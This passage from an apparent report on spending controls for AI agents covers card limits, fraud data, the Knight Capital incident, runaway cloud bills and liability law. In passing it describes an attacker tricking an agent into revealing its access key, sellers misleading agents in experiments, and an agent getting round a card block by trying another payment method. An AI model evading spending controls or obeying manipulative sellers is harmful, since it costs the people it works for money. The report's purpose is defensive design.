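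Review works when people do it promptly. In one case GAO examined in 2017, a cardholder spotted a fraudulent iTunes charge, and the agency closed the account and got the money back.

### Split purchases

A cardholder can get around a per-purchase limit by splitting one purchase into several payments. At the Archives, a cardholder with a $5,000 limit needed to pay $5,794.71 for one truck shipment. The cardholder made two payments to the same merchant one minute apart, for $3,209.77 and $2,584.94. Each was under the limit, so both went through.

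The Municipality of Anchorage Office of Internal Audit's *Procurement Card Purchases* (2026) reports that school district employees in the Alaska city sometimes appeared to split purchases to avoid a $2,500 limit, though most employees generally followed the card rules. The same office's *2024 Municipal Procurement Card Review* (2026) found several split purchases by city employees.

Each half of a split looks normal by itself, so checking a random sample is a poor way to find one. Suppose an auditor samples 30 of the 600 purchases that the example agent makes in a year. The chance that the sample includes both halves of a particular split is

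(30 ÷ 600) × (29 ÷ 599),

or about 0.24%. GAO instead searches all the data for payments by the same cardholder to the same merchant on the same day, and then asks the agency for the paperwork.

This search also flags legitimate purchases. In 2017, GAO followed up on seven suspected splits and cleared all of them. In one case, a cardholder paid the same company twice in a day for maintenance on different military homes. Only the paperwork could show that these were separate jobs.

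An issuer could run a similar check before approving a purchase. Let T be the card's total spending at one merchant over the past 24 hours, a the new payment and M a daily limit for each merchant. The issuer would approve the payment only if

T + a ≤ M.

With M set at $5,000, this rule would have blocked the second of the Archives' payments. But it could also have blocked the payment for the second maintenance job if the two jobs together cost more than the limit.

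If the example firm set M at its $25 per-purchase limit, the agent couldn't buy two $20 datasets from one seller on the same day. A daily limit of $100 would allow five, but the agent could still pay for a $400 licence in instalments over four days if the seller agreed. A cumulative limit counts all the instalments together, so splitting the payment doesn't get around it.

### How long fraud lasts

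In theory, the loss under later review grows with the time it takes to notice a problem. The best-known figures on that delay come from *Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026), a report by the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE), a professional body for fraud investigators. It covers 2,402 cases in which people defrauded the organizations they worked for. The median fraud lasted 12 months before detection and cost $104,000. The median duration was 14 months for billing fraud, which includes personal purchases at the employer's expense, and 18 months for fraudulent expense claims.

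Tips uncovered 43% of the frauds, internal audits 15%, managers' reviews 13%, and account reconciliation 5%. Frauds found through tips, internal audits or managers' reviews had typically lasted 12 months, compared with eight months for those found through reconciliation and seven for those found through automated transaction monitoring.

Many firms reconcile every month, so eight months suggests that fraud often goes undetected through several reconciliations before one uncovers it. The employee who makes two wrong $20 purchases a day would cost the firm about $9,600 over eight months, compared with $1,200 over 30 days. A $1,000 monthly limit would reduce the eight-month loss to about $8,000 if the card had no other purchases on it.

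An agent's mistakes may be easier to find than fraud. People who commit fraud usually hide it, and only 11% of ACFE's cases involved no concealment. An agent that buys the same dataset twice by mistake has no reason to forge a receipt, so a bookkeeper who compares the charges should be able to spot the duplicate.

ACFE's cases include only frauds that someone found and investigated, and ACFE notes that they don't represent all occupational fraud. Undiscovered frauds have no detection time, so the true delay could be much longer than 12 months. But the data may also omit some of the quickest detections, because a supervisor who spots a small theft in the first week may deal with it without calling an investigator.

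The same caution applies to ACFE's comparison of controls. Frauds lasted a median of nine months and caused a median loss of $70,000 at organizations that actively monitored their data, compared with 16 months and $150,000 at those that didn't. Monitoring probably helps, but organizations that pay for it are likely to have other good controls too, so monitoring may not explain the whole difference.

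### Blocked categories

The Archives' category list stops purchases at the checkout, but exceptions can weaken it. Auditors tested 24 purchases from merchants outside the standard list. In 19, the agency had added the category without enough information to judge whether the cardholder needed it. A new category stays open until someone removes it, and the Archives had no process for removing categories. If the example firm opened a category so that its agent could make one unusual purchase, the agent could keep buying from that type of merchant for years. An expiry date on each exception or a single-use card for the purchase would prevent this.

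The GO!card, a government card for commuting costs that GAO described in 2017, works only with merchants in seven categories and has a monthly credit limit equal to the employee's approved transit benefit. A firm might want similar limits for an agent with one narrow task. The categories include bus lines and passenger railways, but also Enterprise Rent-A-Car and a general code for government services, so they permit some purchases that have little to do with commuting, up to the credit limit.

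The GO!card had strong checks before payment but weak ones afterwards. It accounted for 11 of the 60 purchases with incomplete records in GAO's sample, because the department that ran it had no formal process for approving purchases after they posted.

Many UK banks let customers block gambling on their cards. While the block is on, the bank declines payments to merchants with a gambling code. A customer who turns it off usually has to wait one to three days before the card works for gambling again, which gives an impulse time to pass.

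An agent may not have impulses that fade, but a delay could still be useful. If an increase in an agent's spending limit took effect after 48 hours, and the firm's owner received a notice immediately, the owner could cancel an increase that an agent or a thief had made with a stolen login. The delay would hurt the firm when it urgently needed a higher limit.

A bank's gambling block covers only its own cards, so the customer may still be able to gamble with another bank's card, by bank transfer, or through a digital wallet that has a different category code. An agent with several ways to pay could get around a block in the same way without intending to. If it has been told to complete the purchase and the card fails, trying the next payment method is an obvious step.

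### Checking each item at the till

Category codes describe the shop, so they can't separate bandages from shampoo at a supermarket. Some American benefit cards solve this by having the shop check each item.

Cards for health spending accounts let people pay for medical products with untaxed money. The shop's till compares each product's barcode with a list of eligible products and adds up the prices of the eligible ones. If a customer buys $12 of bandages and $8 of shampoo, the till requests only $12 from the health card, and the customer pays for the shampoo another way. The payment request includes the eligible amount, so the company that runs the card can refuse anything beyond it.

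WIC, a federal programme that provides food for low-income pregnant women, new mothers and young children, also checks quantities. Each family has a monthly allowance of particular foods, such as milk. The till checks that the product is on the state's approved list and that the family has enough of its allowance left, then deducts the quantity. If a family has one gallon of milk left for the month, WIC will pay for one gallon but not two.

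An allowance of one copy of a dataset, like a signed mandate for one copy, could stop the example agent from buying a duplicate no matter how much money was left in the budget.

These systems demand a lot from merchants. A shop needs a till that can identify every product, an up-to-date copy of the list, and software that divides a basket into eligible and ineligible items. Shops accept this work because the programmes bring them customers, and because packaged groceries and medicines already have standard barcodes. (US tax rules exempt some pharmacies from the item check if at least 90% of their sales are of eligible products.)

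Online sellers of data and software have no comparable system. They would need to agree on product numbers and send them with the payment request, and each firm would need to maintain its own list of permitted products. The issuer would also have to trust the seller, who could send the number of an approved software licence and deliver something else. AP2's check on goods has the same weakness. Item-level checks are therefore most practical for agents that buy standard products from large, established shops.

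### What changes when an agent holds the card

The problems with splitting, broad categories and careless approval probably carry over to agents. They arise from how the bank applies its rules and how people review statements, and neither changes much when software makes the purchases. A smaller finding from the Archives was that an employee had saved a colleague's card number in a personal account on a shopping website. An agent could also leave a reusable card number in a shop account, where another agent or a stranger might use it.

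Other findings depend on the spender being human. More than half of the tips in ACFE's cases came from employees, who may overhear a conversation or see a colleague take something home, and 84% of the fraudsters showed at least one behavioral warning sign. An agent that works alone at night gives colleagues much less to notice. Many tips also came from customers and suppliers, but a seller has little reason to report a customer who buys the same dataset twice.

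Punishment also matters less for agents. Employers dismissed 68% of the fraudsters, and fear of losing a job presumably stops other employees from stealing. An agent has no job to lose, so a surprise audit of its purchases could find mistakes but wouldn't deter it from making them.

The effort involved also discourages people from splitting purchases. An employee who wanted to split a $400 purchase into 20 payments would have to go through the checkout 20 times, and many would give up or ask for a higher limit. An agent can repeat the process without getting tired or bored, so a firm should expect more small payments from an agent than from a person in the same position.

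The largest difference is probably speed. ACFE calculates that the frauds in its study typically cost $9,400 a month. The looping agent would spend that much in about 78 minutes.

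## Reported losses at machine speed and surveys of firms

The best record of software spending money faster than people could stop it comes from stock trading. Knight Capital was an American broker that handled about a tenth of trading in US-listed shares. On 1 August 2012, one of its systems traded by mistake for about 45 minutes, and Knight lost more than $460 million. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the market regulator, investigated and described what failed in unusual detail in *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013). Knight settled without admitting or denying the findings.

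### What went wrong at Knight Capital

Knight's order router split each customer's order into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. Power Peg, an old feature of the router, used a counter to add up the shares already traded and stop once the customer's order was complete. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left it on its servers. In 2005, Knight moved the counter to a different point in the program and didn't test whether Power Peg still worked.

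In late July 2012, Knight installed new code to replace an old feature called Power Peg. A technician missed one of the eight servers, and nobody checked the work. The new code reused the switch that had once turned Power Peg on, so when orders for a new trading programme reached the eighth server on 1 August, they started Power Peg. The feature no longer counted the shares Knight had already traded, so it kept sending out orders.

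Knight's router made 4 million trades from 212 customer orders, or about 1,500 trades a second. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it didn't want, and it had sold another $3.15 billion of shares it didn't own. It lost only about 7% of the combined value because it could sell the unwanted shares and buy shares to cover the ones it had sold. A firm whose agent bought thousands of datasets couldn't resell them, so it might lose nearly everything it spent.

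Knight had a warning before the market opened at 9:30 a.m. From about 8:01, its systems sent staff 97 automatic emails that named the router and an error, "Power Peg disabled". Knight hadn't designed these emails as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them.

Senior staff then saw large positions building up in one account. The monitoring software lagged when trading was heavy, raised no automatic alerts, and didn't display the account's limit, so anyone monitoring the account had to know it already. The account also held trades from several sources, which made the cause hard to find.

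Knight had no procedure for such an incident. Its technicians looked for the fault while the router kept trading, and they removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked. Those servers then started running Power Peg too. The detection delay in the exposure formula therefore has to include any time people spend diagnosing the fault before they stop the spending. The example firm can shorten this delay by letting whoever is on duty freeze the agent's card before anyone looks for the cause.

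### The rule Knight already had to follow

The account where the unwanted shares accumulated had a $2 million limit, which Knight's unwanted positions would have passed in less than a second at that morning's average rate. But Knight hadn't connected the limit to the software that sent orders, so the orders continued. Some of Knight's trading groups also had limits, but these didn't count outstanding orders. A card limit has the same gap if the issuer counts only captured purchases.

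Federal rules already required the missing connection. The SEC adopted its market access rule, Rule 15c3-5, in November 2010, and brokers had to start complying in July 2011, more than a year before the accident. (The SEC gave them until November 2011 for some of its requirements.) A broker with direct access to an exchange needs controls reasonably designed to do two things before an order goes out:

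- Refuse an order that would take a customer, or the broker as a whole, past a credit or capital threshold set in advance.
- Refuse an order that looks wrong because of its price or size, alone or together with others over a short period, or because it seems to be a duplicate.

The first works like a cumulative limit on a card. The second resembles a per-purchase limit combined with a velocity limit and a check for duplicates. The broker must also review its controls at least once a year, and its chief executive must certify that they comply.

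Knight's compliance staff reviewed its controls in 2011 and concluded that they satisfied the rule. The staff mostly listed the existing controls and confirmed that they worked as intended. They didn't consider what would happen if the router malfunctioned, or that the monitoring software couldn't stop an order. In March 2012 the chief executive signed a certificate stating that Knight had "processes" to comply with the rule. It should have said that the controls did comply, and he didn't notice the error.

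Knight had also had a smaller accident in October 2011, when a trading desk kept using test data after a weekend exercise, which cost the firm nearly $7.5 million. Knight changed the system involved but didn't consider whether its other systems could fail in a similar way.

The SEC (2013) announced that Knight would pay $12 million to settle the charges, in the first enforcement action under the rule. Knight had a legal duty to enforce limits, a numerical limit on the account, and a signed certificate, but none of these blocked an order. The case can't show how well the rule works at brokers that follow it, because their systems would stop such an accident early and the public might never hear of it.

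### Runaway cloud and AI bills

AI agents have caused smaller losses of the same kind, mostly through computing bills. Cloud providers rent out servers and AI models by the hour or by the request, and often charge afterwards. Software can order more with a single command, without going through a checkout.

Help Net Security's *One runaway AI agent racked up a $50,000 cloud bill* (2026) describes a case study from Mandiant, Google's security consultancy. An accounting agent got stuck in a loop and made more than 15,000 expensive requests in less than an hour, costing about $50,000. No attacker was involved. That averages over four requests a second, at roughly $3.30 each. The looping agent in the earlier examples would take almost seven hours to spend as much, so those examples are not extreme.

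Thieves can spend even faster. Help Net Security's *Stolen AI access leaves companies with cloud bills* (2026) reports that Mandiant and Google also investigated criminals who steal companies' access to AI models and resell it. Some victims' bills grew by more than $100,000 in a day. One thief made over 500,000 requests in less than eight hours, which cost the victim nearly $1 million. A cap on the account would stop a thief's spending as well as a faulty agent's accidental spending.

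A bill can also grow large because nobody notices it. At METR, a research organization that evaluates AI models, an attacker found an agent's exposed control page and got the agent to reveal its access key. The attacker used the key for about three weeks, according to Biometric Update's *Google warns AI agents are automating credential theft at unprecedented scale*. METR valued the credits at about $600,000, or roughly $29,000 a day, a much lower rate than in the eight-hour theft.

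### Budget alerts and hard caps

A cloud customer who sets a "budget" may get only an alert, which is a detective control. Jesse Davies, an AI consultant in Australia, had a budget alert of A$10 (about US$7), but his Google Cloud bill reached A$25,672.86 (about US$18,400), according to Tom's Hardware's *Google Cloud customer wakes up to $18,000+ bill despite $7 budget*. An attacker had found a web service that Davies published months earlier and sent it more than 60,000 requests. By the time Davies got the alert in the morning, Google had already charged A$10,000 to his card. It charged another A$15,000 while he was talking to its support staff.

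Google had set a hard cap of $2,000 a month on his account, but it raises the cap for customers who spend more. When the attacker's spending passed $1,000, Google automatically moved the account to a level with a cap of at least $20,000. Such a cap gives little protection against a runaway bill, because the runaway spending can raise it.

Alerts are slow partly because providers calculate costs slowly. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, updates the figures behind its budget alerts up to three times a day, typically 8 to 12 hours apart. Google's spending caps for its Gemini models, launched in March 2026, take effect after a delay of about 10 minutes, and customers pay for anything they use in that time (Stephen and Babar, 2026, *Giving you more transparency and control over your Gemini API costs*). Stripe's card limits can lag by up to 30 seconds. The table shows how much two agents could spend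 during each delay if nothing else stopped them.

| Control | Stated delay | Looping agent, $7,200 an hour | Mandiant's accounting agent, about $50,000 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stripe card limit | Up to 30 seconds | $60 | About $420 |
| Gemini spending cap | About 10 minutes | $1,200 | About $8,300 |
| AWS budget alert | 8 to 12 hours | $57,600 to $86,400 | $400,000 to $600,000 |

A $1,000 Gemini cap would have cut the accounting agent's cost from $50,000 to about $9,300, still more than nine times the cap. The alert figures are optimistic because someone has to read the alert and act on it.

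#### Caps introduced in 2025 and 2026

Cloud providers have begun to offer caps that stop spending. The strictest is for quantum computers. AWS's *Amazon Braket introduces spending limits feature for quantum processing units* (2025) describes a check that rejects a task before creating it if the task would exceed the remaining budget. Like a card issuer's check, it prevents overspending. Such a check is probably harder to build for AI models, because the cost of a request depends on the length of the answer, which is not known in advance.

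In July 2026, Google extended its caps beyond Gemini with a preview for a few services (Google Cloud, 2026). Google Cloud's *Manage spend cap budgets* warns that enforcement isn't instant and recommends setting the cap slightly below the true limit. When spending passes the cap, Google pauses new requests for the rest of the month, but it finishes requests that are already running and charges for them.

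Each of these caps covers one service in one project, so a firm that used two services in three projects would need six caps. If someone lifts a cap during the month, for example to finish an urgent job, it stays off until the next month unless someone raises the amount. The caps also don't stop rented servers and storage, which keep adding charges until someone shuts them down.

AWS has a broader spending limit, which so far only some customers can use. It pauses a whole project, including its servers, when costs reach the limit. ConductAtlas (2026), which tracks changes to companies' terms, dates the sign-up option that includes these limits to 17 August. AWS won't let a customer set a limit below $20 or below its estimate of the month's spending, which takes the previous month into account. A firm whose agent overspent in May might therefore be unable to set a tight limit in June.

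AWS also offers optional controls that start before a project reaches its limit. AWS can block new servers about seven days before it expects the project to reach the limit, and shut down whatever costs the most about four days before. These controls suit spending that grows gradually, but AWS wouldn't have days to act if an agent spent the whole budget in an hour.

A hard cap can itself cause losses. If a customer chooses the option to shut down whatever costs the most, AWS may delete a custom AI model, which the customer would have to train again. If a project reaches its limit and the customer does nothing for 90 days, AWS permanently deletes the project's data. The earlier examples put the cost of a refused purchase at $30, which would be far too low in these cases.

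#### Paying in advance

Prepayment makes a cloud bill more like a card purchase. According to Google's *Billing*, many new Gemini customers have to buy credit in advance and lose access when it runs out. Billing delays can push the balance below zero, in which case Google takes the difference from the next purchase. AWS has a similar arrangement for beginners, who pay nothing on its free plan until they choose to upgrade, according to InfoQ's *AWS Introduces New Risk-Free Account Plan with Enhanced Free Credits* (2025).

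Automatic top-ups can undo this protection. If Google added $100 each time the balance ran low, an agent spending $7,200 an hour would trigger 72 top-ups an hour. Google recommends automatic top-ups to avoid interruptions, but it also lets customers set a monthly maximum for them.

A card limit's effect also depends on whether the customer pays before or after using the service. With a prepaid account, the issuer can refuse the next top-up, and the agent then runs out of credit. With an account that bills afterwards, the issuer can refuse the charge, but the agent has already used the service and the customer still owes the money. Davies' bill still grew even though the card had run out of funds by the morning.

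### Purchases and payments by AI agents

Two cases from 2026 come closer to an agent making unwanted purchases. In *AI makes mistakes, too*, Albergotti (2026), the technology editor of the news site Semafor, describes his own. He used OpenAI's Codex app, which bought $5 of credit whenever his balance ran low. He asked it to revive an old project and then spent two weeks in Europe with a poor connection. The agent got stuck reviewing the same data repeatedly. When he got home, he found that OpenAI had charged him $5 at a time, on some days more than 20 times, for a total of just under $500.

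Albergotti had never set a limit on the top-ups. A per-purchase limit of $25 wouldn't have blocked any of them, because each charge was $5. If he had paid with a virtual card that had a $50 monthly limit, the issuer would have refused the 11th top-up. This is the clearest reported case in which an ordinary card limit would have helped, though the amount was small.

*AI Agent Blows $6,531 AWS Bill Scanning DN42 Hobby Network* (Cross, 2026) describes the other case, in which someone asked an agent to scan a computer network run by hobbyists. The agent rented five large servers and ran up a bill of $6,531.30 in 24 hours, though one server costing $5 to $10 a month could have done the job. Cross writes for a small AI news site, so this account deserves less confidence than Albergotti's, which is first-hand.

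| Case | Amount and time | Limit in force | What the owner recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Albergotti's top-ups | Just under $500 over several weeks at most | None on top-ups | Nothing |
| Servers for the network scan | $6,531 in 24 hours | None | AWS cut the bill to $1,894 |
| Davies' cloud bill, caused by an attacker | About $18,400 overnight | A $7 alert, and a $2,000 cap that rose automatically | Apparently everything |

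None of the three owners had a clear promise of a refund. One recovered everything, another recovered 71% of the loss on the servers, and Albergotti, who lost the least, got nothing back. He used Codex to write to OpenAI's customer support, which was a chatbot.

None of these cases involves an agent buying the wrong product from a shop. In experiments, dishonest sellers have often led agents to do so, but few real purchases of this kind are well documented. One likely reason is that agents haven't bought much yet. In April, Fortune (2026) described the use of agents for purchases as relatively limited despite strong interest from technology companies and banks. Another is that a wrong $20 purchase is too minor to make the news, and the agent's owner may return the item or never notice the mistake.

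### How often agents overspend

Lists of incidents don't answer this question either. *Agent-Inflicted Damage*, by the data security company Cyera, counts 137 incidents in which an agent damaged a real system, lost money or acted without permission. The text puts 19 of them under financial harm, but the chart shows 10. Even the higher figure is only 14% of the total, and it includes bad trades, runaway bills and other losses. Deleted data and code were several times more common. But people may be more likely to report a deleted database than a wasted $200, so the true mix could be different.

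The largest figures are often the hardest to check. Axios' *AI sticker shock hits corporate America* (2026) quotes an unnamed consultant who said a client, also unnamed, spent half a billion dollars in a month after failing to limit employees' use of Claude. Outsiders cannot confirm the amount or learn what caused the spending, so the figure is a poor basis for setting a budget.

To decide how tight to make a limit, a firm needs to know how likely a runaway month is, which requires counting the months without a runaway as well as those with one. Ten reported runaways in 1,000 months of use would mean about one for every eight years that a firm runs an agent, while ten in a million months would mean one in more than 8,000 years. In the earlier example, a tight $1,000 limit was worth having at the first rate but not at the second, where refusing good purchases would cost more than the limit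 saved. A looser limit that rarely refused anything would be worthwhile at either rate.

The number of losses that limits have prevented is even harder to find. Card issuers could count the payments that limits refuse, but some of those purchases would have been good ones, and a single agent stuck in a loop can produce hundreds of refusals. A better estimate would come from comparing similar agents with and without a limit, or the same agents before and after a firm introduces one, as economists did with Medicare's ambulance rides.

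The documented cases are still useful for choosing a limit, because they show how fast money was spent and how long the spending went on. Spending ranged from about $100 a day, on the busiest days of Albergotti's loop, to about $125,000 an hour in the eight-hour theft. It lasted from less than an hour to about three weeks. A firm can test its own settings against the worst of these cases without knowing how common they are.

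### What people say they would allow

Surveys measure interest in AI shopping agents rather than losses. In April 2026, PYMNTS's *AI Shopping Agents Put New Pressure on Payments Companies* reported that 48% of consumers were "at least somewhat interested" in using AI to shop. PYMNTS produced the research with Paymentology, which sells technology to card issuers and gains if agents use more cards. The phrase "at least somewhat interested" also groups mildly curious people with those ready to hand over a card number, and it specifies no amount. Someone might let an agent spend $20 on groceries but not $400 on a flight.

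In a March 2025 survey by the consultancy Bain, American shoppers were wary of buying through ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini and preferred AI tools connected with familiar shops and payment brands. Bain has since found them more willing to shop with the AI companies, and it attributes the change to experience with the tools. Bain advises banks and card issuers on this market, so it too has a commercial interest.

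Neither result measures the share of people who have let an agent pay. The 48% interest is consistent with the limited use that Fortune reported in the same month, because people can say yes to a survey without spending or risking anything.

The same gap between attitude and practice can exist within companies. Ramakrishnan writes in *Set a cap on overage spend, or pre-pay for it* that business users of Kiro, AWS's AI coding tool, had asked for a spending ceiling they could control. Until AWS added one, they kept using the tool and learned what they had spent beyond their plan from the next month's invoice.

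Finance chiefs' answers would be more relevant to the example firm than shoppers' answers, provided the questions were about practice. A finance chief who calls herself "comfortable with agents making payments" might mean $50 a month on a locked card or open access to the main account. More useful questions would be how many of the company's agents could pay for something last month, what limit the bank or issuer enforced on each, how many payments it refused, and how many of the refused payments the company had wanted.

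## Law and contracts: who bears the loss and what can be recovered

If a firm can get its money back, finding a bad purchase at the end of the month is more useful, and a spending limit saves the firm less. US law protects cardholders well against thieves, but much less against an agent they have allowed to pay.

### The US rules

Two federal regulations protect consumers. Regulation E covers debit cards and electronic transfers from personal accounts, and Regulation Z covers credit cards. According to an article on Mondaq, a consumer who notifies the bank properly can usually lose at most $50 to unauthorized credit card payments and $500 to unauthorized debit card payments.

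These caps don't apply when someone the consumer trusted with the card exceeds the authority the consumer gave them. The CFPB's *§ 1005.2 Definitions*, part of Regulation E from the US consumer finance regulator, makes the consumer "fully liable" when a family member or co-worker does this, until the consumer tells the bank that this person may no longer make transfers. The CFPB's *§ 1026.12 Special credit card provisions* has almost the same rule for credit cards.

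The $50 cap also covers credit cards issued to businesses. But a company with ten or more employee cards from one issuer can agree to accept more liability, so a larger firm should check its contract. The ten cards must be for employees, so a three-person firm with 20 agent cards would seem to keep the cap. Mercury offers agent cards as both debit and credit, and a firm that chooses debit gives up the federal cap because Regulation E doesn't cover business accounts.

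Article 4A of the Uniform Commercial Code, which every state has adopted in nearly identical form, governs business bank transfers. Goodwin's *Authorizing Agentic Payments* (2026), an analysis by a US law firm, explains that a bank and its customer can agree on a security procedure for checking payment orders. If the procedure is commercially reasonable and the bank follows it in good faith, the customer generally bears the loss for a payment even if nobody authorized it.

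The table applies these rules to three cases.

| Case | Credit card | Business bank transfer |
|---|---|---|
| A thief uses the agent's card or account | The cardholder owes at most $50, unless a larger firm has agreed otherwise | The firm usually pays if the bank followed the agreed procedure |
| The agent breaks its instructions but stays within the limit | The cardholder usually pays | The firm usually pays |
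| The provider lets a payment through above the limit | Unsettled, and depends heavily on the contract | The bank may have to pay if it ignored a written limit |

#### A thief uses the card

If a thief copies the card number from the agent's computer and shops online, the firm may not owe even $50. Under the CFPB's official comments, an issuer can't hold the cardholder liable when an unauthorized person orders online using only the details on the card.

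The law is less clear when a dishonest seller tricks the agent. If the seller gets the card number from the agent and uses it, the firm can argue that the seller obtained the card by fraud, which counts as unauthorized use. If the agent makes the payment itself, the issuer can argue that the firm authorized the agent to use the card.

#### The agent breaks its instructions

The closest precedent is the Second Circuit's decision in *Towers World Airways Inc. v. PHH Aviation Systems Inc.* (1991). A company gave the pilot of its leased jet a fuel card, and a company officer testified that he had told the pilot to use it only for flights that benefited the company. The pilot also charged $89,025 of fuel for other customers' charter flights, and the company had to pay.

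The court relied on apparent authority, which exists when the cardholder's conduct gives a merchant good reason to think the person using the card has permission. The fuel sellers couldn't tell a permitted flight from a forbidden one. A data seller likewise can't tell whether the example firm wanted a second copy of a dataset. If the $1,000 budget exists only in the agent's instructions, the firm will probably owe everything the agent spends.

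Goodwin's lawyers describe disputes between users and their banks as "largely settled" in the banks' favour, but they are interpreting rules written for people. Regulation E defines a person as a human or an organization, and software is neither. A bank could argue that the consumer made the payment by using software, or that the company running the agent made it with the consumer's permission. The consumer would probably have to pay in either case. But according to Chargeflow, a company that handles payment disputes, regulators had not applied the authority test to AI agents by November 2026.

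Whether the user can recover the money from the agent's provider is much less certain. In Goodwin's example, an agent books a flight that meets every stated condition but leaves one hour to change planes, clear customs and recheck bags. The traveller could argue that a usable ticket was an implied condition. A court would have to consider what the traveller asked for, how the agent interpreted the request and what records exist.

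Consumers who pay by credit card can also withhold payment from the issuer if a merchant won't resolve a complaint about the goods, generally for purchases above $50 made in their own state or within 100 miles of home. Goodwin expects that some consumers who simply dislike an agent's choice will claim there was a problem with the goods or their delivery, and that merchants will bear the cost. The example firm can't withhold payment this way because the right covers only consumer credit.

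#### The provider lets a payment through above the limit

For bank transfers, a written limit can help the firm. The Arizona Legislature's *47-4A202. Authorized and verified payment orders* requires a bank that relies on its security procedure to prove that it also followed any written customer instruction restricting payment orders. If the firm told its bank in writing to refuse agent transfers above $1,000 a month and the bank sent $5,000, the bank would struggle to prove that it had followed the instruction.

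The bank could still argue that the agent had authority under general agency law. But the Second Circuit noted that someone who knows about a limit on an agent's authority normally can't rely on the agent appearing to have more, and the bank would have known about the $1,000 limit.

A limit set in an app may not count as a written instruction everywhere. The *Maine Revised Statutes* now accept an instruction "evidenced by a record", newer wording that should make a saved app setting easier to rely on.

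The Second Circuit thought that telling a card issuer about private restrictions didn't help the cardholder, because the issuer couldn't pass them on to every merchant. Other courts had disagreed with each other on this point. The Second Circuit's reasoning seems weaker when the issuer itself has offered to check each purchase against the limit. But the contract may excuse a failure of that check, as Visa's terms do.

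### The UK and the EU

UK and EU rules require strong customer authentication when a customer starts an electronic payment, which normally means passing two independent checks, such as a PIN and a fingerprint. Freshfields' *Agentic AI in the payments chain* (2026) notes that an agent can't pass these checks in the usual way, and that no current rule explicitly covers this case. One solution is a temporary token that shows the customer passed the checks earlier and restricts what the agent may do. The UK's variable recurring payments work similarly, since the customer confirms the limits with the bank once.

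In both places, the provider normally has to refund a payment that the customer didn't authorize. As in the US, the difficulty is whether the customer's earlier consent covers what the agent did. Freshfields treats liability for an agent that exceeds its spending limit as an open question.

Freshfields suggests that UK regulators might borrow from the rules on push payment fraud, in which a criminal tricks someone into sending a bank transfer. The sender's provider must reimburse the consumer in most cases, up to £85,000, and the recipient's provider pays half. Under similar rules for agents, if a criminal tricked a consumer's agent into sending £20,000, each provider would pay £10,000, so both would have a reason to stop such payments. These rules wouldn't help a customer whose agent buys the wrong item from an honest seller.

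British authorities were still deciding what to change in 2026:

- In March, the competition authority confirmed that existing consumer law applies to agents' transactions, according to The Payments Association's *Agentic commerce in UK retail*.
- On 25 March, the FCA said it would consider "whether change or development of regulation is needed" for agents' payments, as Payment Expert (2026) reported.
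- In July, the government asked whether the rules on authentication, consent and liability for unauthorized payments should change, according to Ashfords' *When an AI agent makes the wrong payment, who carries the loss?*. Its response was due in the last quarter of the year.

The government also plans to move parts of the authentication requirements into the FCA's rules and guidance, according to the *Joint response from the Financial Conduct Authority and the Payment Systems Regulator*. That should make those requirements easier to adapt for agents.

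In the EU, new payment rules would make technical service providers liable if they fail to support strong authentication, according to the legal blog The Fine Print (2026). These companies support payments without holding the money, and could include some agent providers. They would be liable for direct losses up to the value of each affected transaction. Chargeflow reports that no law in force in the US, EU or UK in November was written for agents' purchases, and that the EU's proposed Digital Fairness Act would be the first.

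### What Mercury and American Express promise

A contract can give customers more protection than the law does, but Mercury's terms for agent cards mostly follow the usual rule. Mercury holds a business responsible for its agent's purchases, just as it would for an employee's. The business keeps its normal dispute rights, and Mercury treats theft of the card details by an outsider as ordinary fraud. The terms specifically say that the customer's own agent doesn't count as an outsider, so a business can't report a looping agent's purchases as fraud.

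American Express went further on 14 April 2026, when it pledged to protect customers from charges caused by agents' errors. The pledge applies "in the future", and American Express' *The next generation of commerce* sets these conditions:

- The customer uses an eligible US credit card issued by American Express.
- The agent is registered with American Express and connected to its developer kit.
- The agent has sent American Express the customer's authenticated instructions.
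- The purchase differs from those instructions.
- The customer has first tried to return the purchase, where possible.

American Express would then cover the full price and other reasonable charges that the error directly caused. It may reject claims based on subjective instructions, and it can change the terms at any time.

If the example firm authenticates an instruction to buy one dataset for no more than $25 and the agent pays $40, the error is easy to prove. If the agent pays $24 when another seller charges $20 for the same dataset, the purchase matches the instruction and the firm has no claim. The pledge is more useful to customers who give precise instructions. It doesn't yet appear to protect anyone, because the system for sending those instructions had no live integrations in October.

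### Disputing a charge

The card networks have their own process for recovering money from merchants. Stripe's *Issuing disputes* and *Dispute reasons* describe the requirements for its customers.

| Problem | Deadline | How the merchant can win |
|---|---|---|
| The merchant charged more than the authorized amount | 65 days on Visa, 80 on Mastercard | By proving it had a valid authorization |
| The merchant charged twice for one purchase | 110 days on Visa, 80 on Mastercard | By proving the charges were for different purchases |
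| A thief used the card | Usually 110 days | By proving the cardholder took part |
| The goods didn't match their description | Usually 110 days after expected delivery | By proving the goods matched |

When a merchant gets approval for $75 but collects $92, as in Stripe's example, the customer can dispute only the extra $17, and only after the merchant has collected the money. The customer may have no claim if network rules let the merchant add that much. To dispute the charge, the customer submits an explanation and any useful documents, such as a record of the $75 approval. Stripe allows only one submission, which can't be changed later. The merchant has up to 30 days to respond, and the whole process typically takes 30 to 90 days.

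Stripe keeps an unsubmitted dispute open for 110 days after the charge clears, but both networks set shorter deadlines for disputing an overcharge. A firm that checked its accounts quarterly would find a 3 January overcharge on 1 April, 88 days later. Stripe would still show the dispute as open, but the networks' deadlines would have passed, whereas a monthly check would have found the charge in time.

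Most of the example agent's mistakes don't fit any of these categories. If the agent orders the same dataset twice, the seller can show that it received two orders. The firm also can't claim fraud, because Stripe tells customers to confirm that nobody they know made the purchase. The firm's only way to recover the money may be a voluntary refund from the seller.

Even when the fraud is real, the networks limit how many purchases a customer can dispute. They reject a fraud dispute if the customer has already submitted more than 35 on the same card within 120 days. If a thief made 2,500 purchases of $20, the firm could dispute only about $700 of the $50,000 this way and would have to rely on the legal cap for the rest.

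#### Unread statements

Paying a card bill without checking it can weaken a firm's legal position. FindLaw's *DBI Architects, P.C. v. American Express Travel-Related Services Co., Inc* records a 2004 case in which an accounting manager had herself added to her employer's card account without permission. She charged about $133,000 of personal purchases over ten months. Each monthly statement listed her name and charges, and she paid the bills with company cheques.

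The appeals court in Washington ruled that the company lost its protection at some point by repeatedly paying the statements, not merely by failing to read them. The company was sure of recovering only $21,749, for the first two months, and a lower court had to decide whether it should get more. In an earlier case, the Second Circuit had held that failing to examine the statements was enough to lose the protection.

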